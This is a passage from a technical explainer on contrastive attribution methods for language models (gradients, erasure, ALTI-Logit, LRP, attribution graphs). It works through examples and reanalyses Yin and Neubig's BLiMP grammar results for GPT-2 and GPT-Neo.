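Each term now has its own weight. If the foil is improbable, its term nearly vanishes, and the result is close to an ordinary explanation of the target's probability, even though the researcher asked a contrastive question.

The same thing happens with erasure. In the "keys" example, suppose that the rest of the vocabulary together counts as one token with a logit of 11, whichever word is blanked. The full prompt then gives "are" a probability of 63% and "is" 14%, a difference of 0.49. Each word's score is the amount this difference falls when the word is blanked, which is 0.71 for "keys", 0.40 for "to" and 0.08 for "cabinet". "To" is back in second place because blanking it shifts most of the probability from the two verbs to the rest of the vocabulary. The score for "cabinet" has changed from negative to positive, even though blanking it raises the odds of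 "are" against "is" from 4.5:1 to 7.4:1.

Yin and Neubig aren't entirely clear about whether they mean a difference in logits or in probabilities. They write q for the model's output and give the logit as an example, but their list of limitations mentions "the difference between model probabilities". The distinction matters to users of Inseq, an open-source toolkit for computing attributions in text-generating models, because it offers both. Inseq's reference page *Step Functions* describes the logit difference as the original function from Yin and Neubig.

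However, the toolkit's own examples use probabilities. One has GPT-2 continue "The manager went home because" with "he was sick", uses "she was sick" as the foil, and applies gradient × input to the probability difference. The tutorial Inseq's *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution* does something similar for a model that translates "I said hi to the manager" into Italian. The model chose the masculine "il manager" over the feminine "la manager", and the word "manager" influenced this choice most. The tutorial describes "il" as "70% more likely" than "la". If that figure is the probability difference the code computes, it means 70 percentage points. For example, probabilities of 80% and 10% would give this difference, and "il" would then be eight times as likely as "la".

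By default, Inseq explains the probability of the next token, with no foil. The "barking" table contradicts the tutorial's justification for this, which is that the step from logits to probabilities "doesn't affect the attribution scores". In that table, the word "from" dropped from first place to last when the explained quantity changed from a logit to a log-probability. Using the probability instead of its logarithm wouldn't restore the order, because that only multiplies the whole map by a constant.

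Users can request the logit difference directly. They can also keep the probability function and turn on an option that makes it subtract log-probabilities, as Inseq's source code shows. At the position where the two texts first differ, both settings give the same result apart from rounding, because Z cancels.

After that position, the difference in logits and the difference in log-probabilities no longer agree. Inseq accepts whole sentences as the target and the foil and pairs their tokens one to one, unless the user supplies a different alignment. In the GPT-2 example, the next pair is "was" after "he" and "was" after "she". The two contexts have different values of Z, so the difference between the logits isn't a logarithm of odds. Log-probabilities are safer there, but the score now measures how the earlier pronoun affects the word "was".

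### What the methods cost

Gradients take little compute for a single pair of tokens. One forward pass gives the logits, and one backward pass gives the gradient of z(t) − z(f) for every token in the prompt. Erasure needs one forward pass for the full prompt and another for each token it blanks out, so a prompt of 20 tokens takes 21 passes. For the agent tasks in the previous section, where the inputs averaged more than 12,000 tokens, erasure would take more than 12,000 passes, each over a very long text. Contrast adds almost no compute to either method, because the foil's logit comes out of the same passes as the target's.

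Yin and Neubig warn that erasure may become impractical with long inputs and many foils. They are clearly right about long inputs, but having many foils should favour erasure over gradients. Each forward pass gives logits for the entire vocabulary, so the same 21 passes are enough for one foil or 10,000. Ordinary backpropagation needs a separate backward pass for each token whose gradient map the researcher wants.

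Yin and Neubig's largest experiment applied two gradient methods to 80 target words, with 10,000 foils and 500 sentences for each target, for a total of 800 million explanations. Producing and grouping the explanations took about 48 hours on eight GPUs. Yin and Neubig left out erasure because it was slower, which would be true if the code reran the erased prompts for every foil. If the code had stored the logits from each run, erasure would probably have been faster than the gradient methods.

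Erasure also needs less access to the model. Gradients require the network's weights, but the erasure score depends only on differences between logits from the same run, so log-probabilities work just as well:

S(t over f) = [log p(t) − log p(f)] − [log p′(t) − log p′(f)]

A researcher could apply erasure to a commercial model through an online service, as long as the service reports log-probabilities for both tokens in every run. The researcher couldn't set an embedding to zero from outside the model, so they would have to delete the word or replace it with another. Deleting a word also moves the later words forward by a position, and the scores may differ from those obtained with zeros.

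### Faults that a foil does not fix

Gradients describe only the effect of a very small change. If part of the network has levelled off, a word can be decisive and still have a gradient near zero. This problem is called gradient saturation, and Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, lists it as a weakness of gradient-based saliency maps.

Suppose a word sends a signal of 3 to a unit that passes on at most 1, and the unit's output is added directly to the logit of "are". Changing the signal from 3 to 2.9 has no effect, so the gradient is zero. Blanking out the word cuts the signal to 0 and lowers the logit by 1. If the unit also feeds the logit of the foil, "is", the foil's gradient through that unit is zero too, so subtracting the two gradients doesn't recover the word's effect.

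Using logits avoids saturation in the softmax. When the target has a probability of 99%, the weights on its rivals in the log-probability formula add up to only 1%, so the scores shrink towards zero for every word. The logit difference doesn't have these weights, but it doesn't prevent units inside the network from levelling off.

Erasure measures the effect of a full-sized change, but it replaces the word's embedding with zeros, which isn't the embedding of any real word. Models learn from text without such gaps, so some of the shift in the logits may be a reaction to the unusual input. Contrast removes this effect if it moves the target and the foil equally, as a general loss of confidence might. But the damaged prompt could also push the model towards whichever verb is more common, and this shift would be included in the missing word's contrastive score.

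Both approaches also score words one at a time, which can mislead when words matter jointly. In "Many teenagers were helping", both "Many" and "teenagers" indicate a plural, so either might be enough to give "themselves" a higher logit than "herself". Suppose the difference between the two logits is 2.0 with both words present, 1.9 with either one missing and −1.0 with both missing. Erasure gives each word a score of 0.1, and a reader would conclude that neither matters much, although removing both reverses the prediction.

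The opposite error occurs when two words work only as a pair. If the logit difference is 2.0 with both words and drops to 0 when either is removed, each word gets a score of 2.0. The scores then add up to 4.0, twice the difference they are meant to explain. Choosing another foil changes which logits are compared, but the method still tests each word alone. Blanking out pairs would catch both errors but take more computation, since a 20-token prompt has 190 pairs and over a million subsets of all sizes. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which the next section covers, divides the output among the words instead of removing them.

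### Replacing a word with an average of alternatives

A gap in the prompt is unnatural, so one can fill it with other words. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, do this with every token in the vocabulary. Their score for a prompt token is

log [ p(response | prompt) / p(response | prompt with the token's identity unknown) ]

Shilpika and colleagues keep the token's position but let any token occupy it. To get the lower probability, they put each vocabulary token in that position, compute the probability of the response, and average the results, weighting each replacement by how well it fits the rest of the prompt. They find this weight with Bayes' rule because models predict only forwards. They multiply the replacement's probability after the preceding words by the probability of the following words once the replacement is in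 place, then divide by the sum of these products over all replacements.

Suppose that only "keys" and "key" fit the gap in "The ___ to the cabinet", with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. If "are" has a probability of 63% after "keys" and 5% after "key", its average probability is 0.4 × 63% + 0.6 × 5%, or about 28%. The score for "keys" is log(0.63 / 0.28), or about 0.8.

Shilpika and colleagues don't use foils, and they score whole responses rather than single tokens. But subtracting the foil's score from the target's would give a contrastive version of their method. If "is" has a probability of 14% after "keys" and 80% after "key", its average is about 54% and its score is −1.3, so "keys" would get a contrastive score of about 2.1 for "are" over "is". Swapping and chaining would work as before, since the result is a difference between two ordinary scores.

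The score now compares a word with the words that usually appear in its place, instead of with a gap, so predictable words cannot get high scores. The average includes the original token with weight B, so it can't be smaller than B times the probability of the response to the actual prompt, and the ordinary score is at most −log B. If the model gives "to" a 90% probability of appearing between "keys" and "the cabinet", "to" can score no more than 0.11, however much deleting it would damage the sentence. Even with no foil, this would push "to" far down the list in the "keys" example.

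Shilpika and colleagues tested their score on six small models and seven prompts, using four measures of whether the scores match the model's behaviour. Most of these check how much the response's probability falls when the highest-scoring tokens are replaced, or how well those tokens alone sustain it. The score usually did better than five other methods, including gradient × input and a version of erasure, or came close to the best. But seven prompts are few, and in at least one of the tests they replaced tokens rather than deleting them, which resembles how their own method works.

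The method takes a lot of computation. GPT-2 would need about 50,000 runs for each token of the prompt, whereas erasure needs one, and models with larger vocabularies need more. Shilpika and colleagues suggest averaging over only the most probable replacements, but leave that to future work. The replacements are also not always natural. In the word "Passage", a small Llama model favoured "entence" over "age" as the second token, which produces "Passentence". The method also still varies one position at a time, so it could give "Many" and "teenagers" low scores for the same reason that erasure does.

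## Splitting the logit difference across layers and tokens

Gradient and erasure methods score the words of a prompt but don't show what happens between the first layer and the last. Researchers who split the logit difference inside the network usually start from the last layer, where calculating it takes a single dot product.

### The difference between two output vectors

By the last layer, the model has built up a list of numbers at the final position of the prompt, known as the final hidden state. It also stores an output vector of the same length for every token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of the final hidden state, h, with that token's output vector, u. For a target t and a foil f, Tan and colleagues therefore write the logit difference as

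z(t) − z(f) = h · u_t − h · u_f = h · (u_t − u_f)

The prompt can affect the choice between the two tokens only by moving h along the direction u_t − u_f. This may be partly why similar foils give similar explanations. If "crying" and "sobbing" have nearly the same output vector, subtracting either one from the vector for "barking" leaves nearly the same direction.

The hidden state is a sum. In a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2 and Qwen3, each position in the text has a running total called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, and each layer adds two updates. One comes from an attention block, which brings in information from other positions. The other comes from an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which processes the information already at that position. A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so each update makes a separate contribution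 to the logit difference.

There is one complication. Most models normalise the running total before they apply the output vectors. In the version that Qwen3 uses, the model divides the total x by r(x), roughly the square root of the average of its squared entries, and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. If x is the sum of the parts x_0, x_1 and so on, then

z(t) − z(f) = [x_0 · d + x_1 · d + …] / r(x)

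where d is u_t − u_f with the learned weights multiplied in. The parts still add up exactly, but they share a divisor that depends on all of them. (GPT-2's version also subtracts the average entry, which doesn't disturb the sum, and adds a fixed vector, which favours one of the tokens by the same amount whatever the prompt.)

Suppose the total is (7, 17) and d is (1, 0). Then r(x) is 13 and the logit difference is 7/13, or about 0.54. If one block contributed (0, 16) to the total, its share of the difference is zero, because (0, 16) · (1, 0) = 0. But without that block the total would be (7, 1), r(x) would be 5, and the logit difference would be 1.4. The split is exact for one run, but it doesn't predict what the model would do with a part missing.

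### Projecting onto the contrast between two labels

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, had already used the difference between two output vectors for programs that sort texts into a few labels. Such a classifier has one output vector per label. For a predicted label and an alternative, they define u as the first label's vector minus the second's and project the hidden state onto it:

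projection of h = (u · h / u · u) u

The projection discards everything at right angles to u, since those directions support both labels equally.

One of their examples is a biography that a classifier labels "dentist". Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, 3 for medical content and 2 for dental content, and the output vectors are (1, 1) for "dentist", (1, 0) for "surgeon" and (0, 0) for "accountant". With "surgeon" as the foil, u is (0, 1) and the projection is (0, 2), which removes the medical content. With "accountant" as the foil, u is (1, 1) and both numbers contribute to the logit difference, which is 5.

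To score a word, Jacovi and colleagues replace it with a mask token and measure how far this quantity falls:

p(label) / [p(label) + p(foil)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(z(label) − z(foil)))]

The right-hand side follows from the softmax formula and depends only on the logit difference. The score is therefore contrastive erasure on a scale from 0 to 1. The projection does not affect the score, because u · h is the same before and after projecting. It does produce a hidden state that keeps only the contrast, but that state is always a multiple of u, so given u, a single number specifies it.

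The same measure can rank foils for a given piece of evidence. Jacovi and colleagues tried this on a model that decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Such models tend to answer "entailment" when all the content words of the second sentence also appear in the first. Removing information about this overlap from the hidden state lowered the measure for "entailment" by 0.433 with "neutral" as the foil, but by only 0.006 with "contradiction". The model had used the overlap to decide between entailment and neutrality, but hardly at all to decide between entailment and contradiction.

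The hidden state doesn't show which words the evidence came from. Jacovi and colleagues identified those words by masking them. Other methods trace the logit difference back through the layers.

### Adding up each layer's update

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduces ALTI-Logit, which splits an attention block's update into a sum of vectors, one from each position the block can read. The split treats the attention weights and the scale of the block's normalisation as fixed at their values in that run. The dot product of each vector with u_t − u_f is the amount that its position added to the logit difference at that layer.

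The simplest way to turn these amounts into word scores is to add up each position's contributions over all the layers, but this ignores how information moves between positions. After a few layers, the position of "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet" also holds information about "keys". ALTI-Logit therefore estimates what share of each position's hidden state came from each word of the prompt, with shares that add up to 1, and divides the position's contribution among the words by those shares. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first position and a quarter of the second, so it receives 10 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 = 6. The contrastive score is the target's score minus the foil's, so the rules for swapping and chaining foils also hold here.

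The shares measure how much of a hidden state comes from each word, not which part of it mattered. If "keys" makes up a quarter of the state at "cabinet" but supplies all the information that the subject is plural, it gets only a quarter of the credit. ALTI-Logit also holds the attention weights fixed, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another.

The scores don't add up to the full logit difference either, because the method doesn't split up the MLP updates. Ferrando and colleagues examined those separately and found individual components that help with grammar. One raises singular nouns over plural ones after "this" or "that", such as "movie" over "movies" after "William described this".

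Ferrando and colleagues found that the layers that changed the logit difference most were generally also the ones where ALTI-Logit gave high scores to the words that decide the grammar. For "A report about the Impressionists has", with "have" as the foil, the largest updates in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL came at layers 28, 35 and 40. In sentences where the verb was further from its subject, the updates grew towards the last layers. They take this as a sign that the model determines agreement in such sentences only after it has gathered enough context.

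They also compared GPT-2 XL's correct predictions with cases where it preferred the ungrammatical word. The words that should have determined the choice added less to the logit difference in the failures, and errors were much more likely when those words contributed only marginally. Contributions must be lower on average in the failures, because their total is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong. It is more informative that the decisive words contributed less, since the shortfall could have come instead from the MLP blocks or from misleading words elsewhere in the sentence.

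Researchers who look for circuits, the small sets of components that carry out a task, measure the same logit difference but also intervene in the network. They run the model on two matched prompts, copy part of its internal state from one run into the other, and check how much the logit difference changes. This supplies the second actual run that Lipton's account requires, but Tan and colleagues point out that a suitable second prompt is often hard to construct for a real-world failure. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", where the correct name is "Evelyn" and the alternative is "Lee". Without intervening, Ferrando and colleagues found large updates from the correct name in layers 10 and 11, where Wang and colleagues had located attention heads that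 raise or lower that name's logit. Zhang and Nanda (2024) studied the choice of metric for these experiments. The choice can matter a great deal, since the score in the "cabinet" example changed sign between logits and probabilities.

### Passing the difference back by local rules

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backward from the logit difference at the output. At each layer, it divides the difference among the numbers that produced it, until it reaches the input tokens. Researchers first developed LRP to score the pixels of an image. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to transformers but traced relevance back only as far as the attention heads, because the aim was to find out which heads mattered.

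The amount assigned to each number is its relevance. For a simple sum, LRP divides the relevance in proportion to what each input contributed. If a unit's value is 3 because one input added 4 and another subtracted 1, and the unit has a relevance of 6, the inputs get 8 and −2, which still add up to 6. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes this as a conservation principle, under which the relevances in every layer add up to the logit that the method explains.

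When a unit applies a nonlinear function to a single input, LRP assigns all of the unit's relevance to that input. LRP can therefore handle the saturated unit from the previous section, which received a signal of 3, passed on at most 1 and had a gradient of zero. The unit added 1 to the logit of "are", so LRP gives the word that produced the signal a relevance of 1, the same as its erasure score. If the unit also adds 1 to the logit of "is", it contributes nothing to the logit difference and the word's relevance is zero.

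LRP can reach the same result with an ordinary backward pass by replacing some of the slopes. The saturated unit's true slope is 0, but replacing it with the unit's output divided by its input, 1/3, gives an input × slope score of 3 × 1/3 = 1. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) explains that the same method works for a whole transformer if you change the slopes at the curved functions, the attention blocks and the normalisation steps, run one backward pass, and multiply the result by the input. This is gradient × input with a modified gradient, and it takes about as much compute as the ordinary version.

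Early implementations of LRP for transformers skipped the MLP blocks. Tan and colleagues used AttnLRP, a version of LRP with rules designed for attention. AttnLRP relaxes the conservation principle, so its scores may not add up to the logit difference.

Relevance can be lost because many units add a fixed number, called a bias, to what they receive. Suppose the unit above also has a bias of 1, which brings its value to 4, and a relevance of 8. The inputs get 8 and −2 as before, and the remaining 2 goes to the bias, so no word receives it. Relevance can also be lost in the softmax that produces attention weights. It turns raw scores of 0 and 0 into weights of 0.5 and 0.5, but multiplying an input of 0 by any slope gives 0, so no relevance can pass through.

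Tan and colleagues also rescale the scores for display. The beginning-of-text marker and other special tokens often receive very large scores, because models tend to direct spare attention to them. Tan and colleagues therefore grey out these tokens and divide every other score by the largest one that remains. The colours in their heatmaps show each word's score relative to the others, not its contribution in logits.

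*DeltaTrace*, from October 2026, describes a method whose scores add up exactly. It runs the model twice, once on the original prompt and once with the chosen words replaced by an end-of-sequence token. In the backward pass, it replaces every slope with the change in a unit's output between the two runs, divided by the change in its input. In attention blocks, where the weights and the information they carry both change, it splits their joint effect equally between them.

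The published method in *DeltaTrace* explains the log-probability of one fixed response and has no option for a foil. But the proof that the scores add up applies to any single number the network computes, so a researcher could presumably start from z(t) − z(f) instead, though the paper's experiments don't try this. The scores would then add up to the change in the logit difference when all the chosen words are masked, rather than to the logit difference itself.

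### Attribution graphs

Tan and colleagues use an attribution graph to map the routes by which each word influences the output, which a single score per word doesn't show. Each node is the hidden state at one position and layer, and its value is that state's relevance to the logit difference. Each edge shows how much of a later node's relevance comes from an earlier node.

Write h_i for a hidden state in the earlier layer, h_j for one in the later layer, and g_j for the modified gradient of the logit difference with respect to h_j. The relevance of the later node is h_j · g_j. To find the edge from i to j, Tan and colleagues hold g_j fixed and apply gradient × input to that product:

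edge from i to j = h_i · [gradient of (h_j · g_j) with respect to h_i]

Suppose each hidden state is a single number, 2 for "keys" and 1 for "cabinet". The next layer computes a new value for "cabinet" by adding half of the value for "keys" to the old value for "cabinet", which gives 2. If the logit difference has a slope of 0.75 with respect to this new value, the node's relevance is 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. The edge from "keys" is 2 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.75, and the edge from the old state of "cabinet" is also 0.75. If the layer also added a bias of 0.4, the node's relevance would rise to 1.8 while the edges stayed the same, so no edge in the graph would account for the extra 0.3.

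A prompt of n tokens has n nodes in the later layer, and finding the edges into each node takes a separate backward pass. Tan and colleagues save time by making B copies of the earlier layer's hidden states and starting from a different later-layer node in each copy. A single backward pass then finds the edges into B nodes, which reduces the number of passes from n to about n/B. With B = 16, a 754-token input to Qwen3-0.6B takes 48 passes instead of 754.

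The time fell from 2.63 seconds to 0.63, so the method was about four times as fast, rather than 16 times, and used about 15 times as much memory. With 1,508 tokens, 16 copies took longer than eight (3.45 seconds compared with 2.67). Tan and colleagues give no timings for longer inputs, such as those in their agent tasks.

The full graph is too dense to read. For each pair of layers, Tan and colleagues keep the strongest edges until they account for 85% of the total, ignoring signs. They also drop nodes with very little relevance and anything that no longer connects to the final prediction.

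Tan and colleagues built graphs for 23 failures that the word scores alone hadn't explained, and tracked the last position's relevance from layer to layer. The biggest jumps typically came between layers 20 and 26 of Qwen3-0.6B's 28 layers, which resembles the late updates that Ferrando and colleagues found in GPT-2. Tan and colleagues suggest that attempts to correct such errors should focus on the last six to eight layers. However, only the last position feeds into the output, so relevance has to collect there by the end, wherever the model did the important computation.

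Tan and colleagues also report that the model draws on context most in the middle layers. Excluding the beginning-of-text marker, other words supplied about 27% of the last position's relevance in the early layers and 51% in the middle layers, but the late-layer figure is almost the same as the middle one. They call the rest "self bias", though their formula also includes whatever the position carried forward from its own earlier state.

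### Masking the highest-ranked tokens

To test whether the scores identify words the model relied on, Tan and colleagues randomly sampled 60 failures from their four benchmarks. They masked the input tokens from highest score to lowest and counted how many they had to mask before the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. They compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, an earlier version of LRP for transformers, and with an ordinary gradient method.

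| Method | Average tokens masked | Failures where the error lost first place |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

The top-ranked tokens clearly helped keep the error ranked first, and both versions of LRP found them faster than the gradient method. Tan and colleagues call the gap between AttnLRP and CP-LRP marginal. In the Shakespearean itinerary, the gradient method gave its highest scores to words like "Japan" and "Shakespearean", whereas both LRP versions favoured "not allowed" and "commas".

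In that example, the words that forbid commas ought to support the foil, so masking them should make the comma more likely, not less. The test is therefore fair only to a method that separates support for the error from support for the alternative. Tan and colleagues cite the gradient norm as the source of their gradient baseline, and the norm has no sign. If that is the version they ran, some of the masked tokens may have been making the error less likely, and part of LRP's advantage could come from its scores having signs. A comparison with contrastive gradient × input or erasure would settle this, but Tan and colleagues included neither.

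Tan and colleagues call the last column the "fix rate", which is too generous. Masking a word can stop the wrong token from ranking first by making the prompt unintelligible, and the new top token may be just as wrong. They don't report how often the foil became the top token, or how often the model went on to give a correct answer. They also don't report results for masking random tokens, so we don't know how easily any masking would have changed these errors.

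The results in *DeltaTrace* are less favourable to AttnLRP. *DeltaTrace* gave Qwen3-8B 13 sets of retrieval and reasoning problems and tested how quickly the log-probability of the model's whole response fell as the top-ranked tokens were masked. AttnLRP did better than masking parts of the prompt separately on only seven of the 13 sets, and worse than the *DeltaTrace* method on all but one. However, none of these problems involved a foil, and the test replaces masked tokens with the same end-of-sequence token that the *DeltaTrace* method uses to compute its scores, which probably favours that method.

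## Checking the scores against known grammatical evidence

The methods in the last two sections all give each word of a prompt a score, but most predictions have no known correct answer to check those scores against. Yin and Neubig therefore used grammar, where a rule often specifies which earlier word determines the choice between two candidates. They tested whether contrastive scores identify that word more reliably than ordinary scores do.

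### The sentences and the rules

The sentences come from BLiMP, the collection of minimal pairs introduced earlier. Linguists wrote grammar templates, a program filled them in, and crowd workers checked the results (*BLiMP*, 2019). Each set of pairs, called a paradigm, isolates one contrast. Yin and Neubig write that they chose 12 of the 67 paradigms, but their tables list only 11. For each paradigm, a rule marks the known evidence, which is the words that determine which token is correct.

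| Type of grammar | Example (target / foil) | Marked word |
|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement (2 paradigms) | Many teenagers were helping themselves / herself | "teenagers", the antecedent |
| Argument structure (1) | Amanda was respected by some waitresses / picture | "respected", the main verb |
| Determiner–noun agreement (4) | Phillip was lifting this mouse / mice | "this", the determiner |
| NPI licensing (1) | Even these trucks have often / ever slowed | "Even" |
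| Subject–verb agreement (3) | A sketch of lights doesn't / don't appear | "sketch", the subject |

An anaphor is a word like "themselves" that refers back to an earlier word, called its antecedent. A negative polarity item (NPI) is a word like "ever" that normally needs a negative or similar word before it, as in "haven't ever slowed".

To apply the rules, a parser called spaCy works out the structure of each sentence, and a companion program, NeuralCoref, finds the words that refer to the same thing as the pronoun. Yin and Neubig acknowledge that both make occasional mistakes.

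### Three measures of alignment

Take the prompt "A sketch of lights", with "doesn" as the target, "don" as the foil and "sketch" as the known evidence. Suppose an ordinary and a contrastive method gave these invented scores:

| | "A" | "sketch" | "of" | "lights" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Contrastive | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The dot product adds up the scores of the marked words, which gives 0.3 for the ordinary map and 0.8 for the contrastive one.

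Probes needed is the number of words you have to check, starting from the highest score, to find a marked one. The ordinary map sends you to "lights" before "sketch", while the contrastive map sends you straight to "sketch". (By Yin and Neubig's definition these results would be 2 and 1. Many of their published values are below 1, though, so they evidently count only the wrong words, which gives 1 and 0.)

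The third measure, mean reciprocal rank (MRR), is the average over all sentences of 1 divided by the rank of the highest-ranked marked word. The ordinary map gets 1/2 here and the contrastive map gets 1. Falling from first to second lowers a sentence's score by 0.5, but falling from fifth to sixth lowers it by only 0.03, so MRR mostly reflects how often a marked word comes first or second.

Ferrando and colleagues later kept only MRR. They point out that the dot product favours the gradient norm, which is never negative, and that the probes-needed score gives largely the same information as MRR. The scores below are therefore MRR unless stated otherwise.

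Random guessing does surprisingly well on this test because the prompts are short. BLiMP sentences average fewer than 10 GPT-2 tokens, according to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), and the prompt stops before the target. In a five-token prompt with one marked token, a random ordering scores on average (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 5, or about 0.46. In "Jeffrey hasn't criticized Donald", only "Jeffrey" comes before the verb, so every method succeeds. Yin and Neubig's random scores reach 0.85 for that paradigm.

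### What Yin and Neubig found

Yin and Neubig tested GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters. They conclude that, overall, contrastive explanations align better with the known evidence than ordinary ones do, for both models and across the three measures. On average, contrast raises GPT-2's MRR from 0.57 to 0.60 for the gradient norm, from 0.58 to 0.64 for gradient × input, and from 0.61 to 0.65 for erasure. For GPT-Neo, the figures rise from 0.59 to 0.61, 0.57 to 0.59, and 0.64 to 0.71. Random scores average 0.58 for GPT-2 and 0.59 for GPT-Neo, so the ordinary gradient methods are no better than chance on average, and most of the contrastive gradient methods are only a little better.

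The dot product is less favourable in one case. For gradient × input on GPT-2, it falls from 0.25 to 0.15 with contrast.

These averages conceal large differences between paradigms. The next two tables give all the MRR scores, with the ordinary score before each arrow and the contrastive score after it. Distance is the average number of tokens from the known evidence to the target, where 1 means the evidence comes immediately before the target.

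**GPT-2**

| Paradigm | Distance | Random | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun | 1.00 | 0.449 | 0.598 → 0.406 | 0.983 → 0.603 | 0.604 → 0.363 |
| Determiner–noun, irregular | 1.00 | 0.437 | 0.616 → 0.380 | 0.984 → 0.507 | 0.628 → 0.352 |
| Subject–verb, irregular plural | 1.11 | 0.760 | 0.917 → 0.843 | 0.912 → 0.864 | 0.617 → 0.673 |
| Subject–verb, regular plural | 1.13 | 0.853 | 0.946 → 0.909 | 0.944 → 0.889 | 0.718 → 0.836 |
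| Determiner–adjective–noun | 2.05 | 0.406 | 0.237 → 0.267 | 0.354 → 0.482 | 0.583 → 0.680 |
| Determiner–adjective–noun, irregular | 2.07 | 0.401 | 0.240 → 0.256 | 0.345 → 0.448 | 0.586 → 0.686 |
| Anaphor number | 2.90 | 0.741 | 0.512 → 0.677 | 0.497 → 0.860 | 0.728 → 0.951 |
| Anaphor gender | 2.94 | 0.718 | 0.478 → 0.809 | 0.468 → 0.791 | 0.764 → 0.964 |
| NPI licensing | 3.19 | 0.604 | 0.510 → 0.787 | 0.463 → 0.759 | 0.556 → 0.684 |
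| Argument structure | 3.27 | 0.378 | 0.699 → 0.749 | 0.233 → 0.412 | 0.362 → 0.500 |
| Subject–verb with a distracting noun | 3.94 | 0.494 | 0.584 → 0.619 | 0.369 → 0.631 | 0.434 → 0.502 |

**GPT-Neo**

| Paradigm | Random | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun | 0.461 | 0.287 → 0.302 | 0.380 → 0.371 | 0.543 → 0.811 |
| Determiner–noun, irregular | 0.456 | 0.324 → 0.310 | 0.419 → 0.374 | 0.548 → 0.755 |
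| Subject–verb, irregular plural | 0.769 | 0.860 → 0.817 | 0.783 → 0.750 | 0.553 → 0.734 |
| Subject–verb, regular plural | 0.849 | 0.906 → 0.898 | 0.852 → 0.879 | 0.694 → 0.842 |
| Determiner–adjective–noun | 0.405 | 0.230 → 0.245 | 0.356 → 0.342 | 0.333 → 0.697 |
| Determiner–adjective–noun, irregular | 0.392 | 0.248 → 0.243 | 0.358 → 0.316 | 0.347 → 0.683 |
| Anaphor number | 0.756 | 0.639 → 0.763 | 0.797 → 0.775 | 0.940 → 0.956 |
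| Anaphor gender | 0.762 | 0.622 → 0.815 | 0.786 → 0.747 | 0.963 → 0.903 |
| NPI licensing | 0.632 | 0.778 → 0.812 | 0.575 → 0.752 | 0.960 → 0.556 |
| Argument structure | 0.379 | 0.727 → 0.721 | 0.416 → 0.409 | 0.444 → 0.517 |
| Subject–verb with a distracting noun | 0.463 | 0.646 → 0.649 | 0.434 → 0.591 | 0.400 → 0.544 |

For GPT-2, contrast raises the score in 7 of the 11 paradigms with the gradient norm, 7 with gradient × input and 9 with erasure. For GPT-Neo, the counts are 6, 3 and 9. In total, contrast raises the score in 41 of 66 comparisons. The contrastive scores beat the random ones in 44 of the 66, and the ordinary scores beat the random ones in 31.

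Counting the paradigms where contrast improved the score makes contrastive gradient × input on GPT-Neo look worse than it is. It scores lower than the non-contrastive version in eight paradigms, but never by more than 0.045. Chance could explain differences of about that size, since the random scores for a single paradigm differ by up to 0.044 between the two tables. Those scores should differ only by chance because the two models split text into the same tokens. The gains for NPI licensing and for subjects with a distracting noun are much larger, at 0.177 and 0.157. Outside those two paradigms, contrast seems to have made little difference to this method on GPT-Neo.

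Erasure has the best record. Contrast raises its score in nine paradigms for each model, though not the same nine. In the plain determiner–noun sentences, contrast lowers the erasure score from 0.604 to 0.363 for GPT-2 but raises it from 0.543 to 0.811 for GPT-Neo.

### Why the distance to the evidence matters

In the first four paradigms in the GPT-2 table, the evidence is always or nearly always next to the target. Contrast lowers the gradient × input score in all four and raises it in the other seven. The ordinary scores are better than chance in those four paradigms and worse than chance in the rest.

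A method that always gives its top score to the last word of the prompt would produce this pattern without detecting any grammar. It scores a perfect 1 when the last word is the evidence. When the evidence is elsewhere in a five-token prompt, the evidence ranks second to fifth. If the method orders the remaining words at random, it averages (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 4, or 0.32, which is worse than the 0.46 for guessing.

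The ordinary explanation tends to highlight the last word, as it did with "from" in the "barking" example. In "Phillip was lifting this", the last word also determines whether "mouse" or "mice" is correct, so the ordinary explanation gets a perfect score for highlighting a word it would have highlighted anyway.

BLiMP allows a check on this, because two of its determiner paradigms differ from the other two mainly by an added adjective, as in "Tracy praises those lucky guys". The determiner still decides the noun, but the last word before the noun is now "lucky". With the adjective, the ordinary gradient × input score for GPT-2 drops from 0.983 to 0.354, while the contrastive score drops only from 0.603 to 0.482. Contrast therefore seems to have removed much of the preference for the last word, which lowers the score where that preference was helping and raises it elsewhere.

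Yin and Neubig correlated each paradigm's distance with the change in MRR due to contrast. For GPT-2, the correlations are 0.84 for gradient × input, 0.73 for the gradient norm and 0.62 for erasure. For GPT-Neo, they are 0.56, 0.41 and −0.51. With 11 paradigms, a correlation must exceed about 0.60 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so only the GPT-2 correlations meet that threshold.

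They take this as a sign that contrastive explanations are better at capturing decisions that require longer-range context. The evidence for that is weak. The longest average distance is under four tokens, and most of the effect comes from the difference between adjacent and non-adjacent evidence. Without the four adjacent paradigms, the gradient × input correlation for GPT-2 falls to about 0.56 across seven points, which could easily be due to chance.

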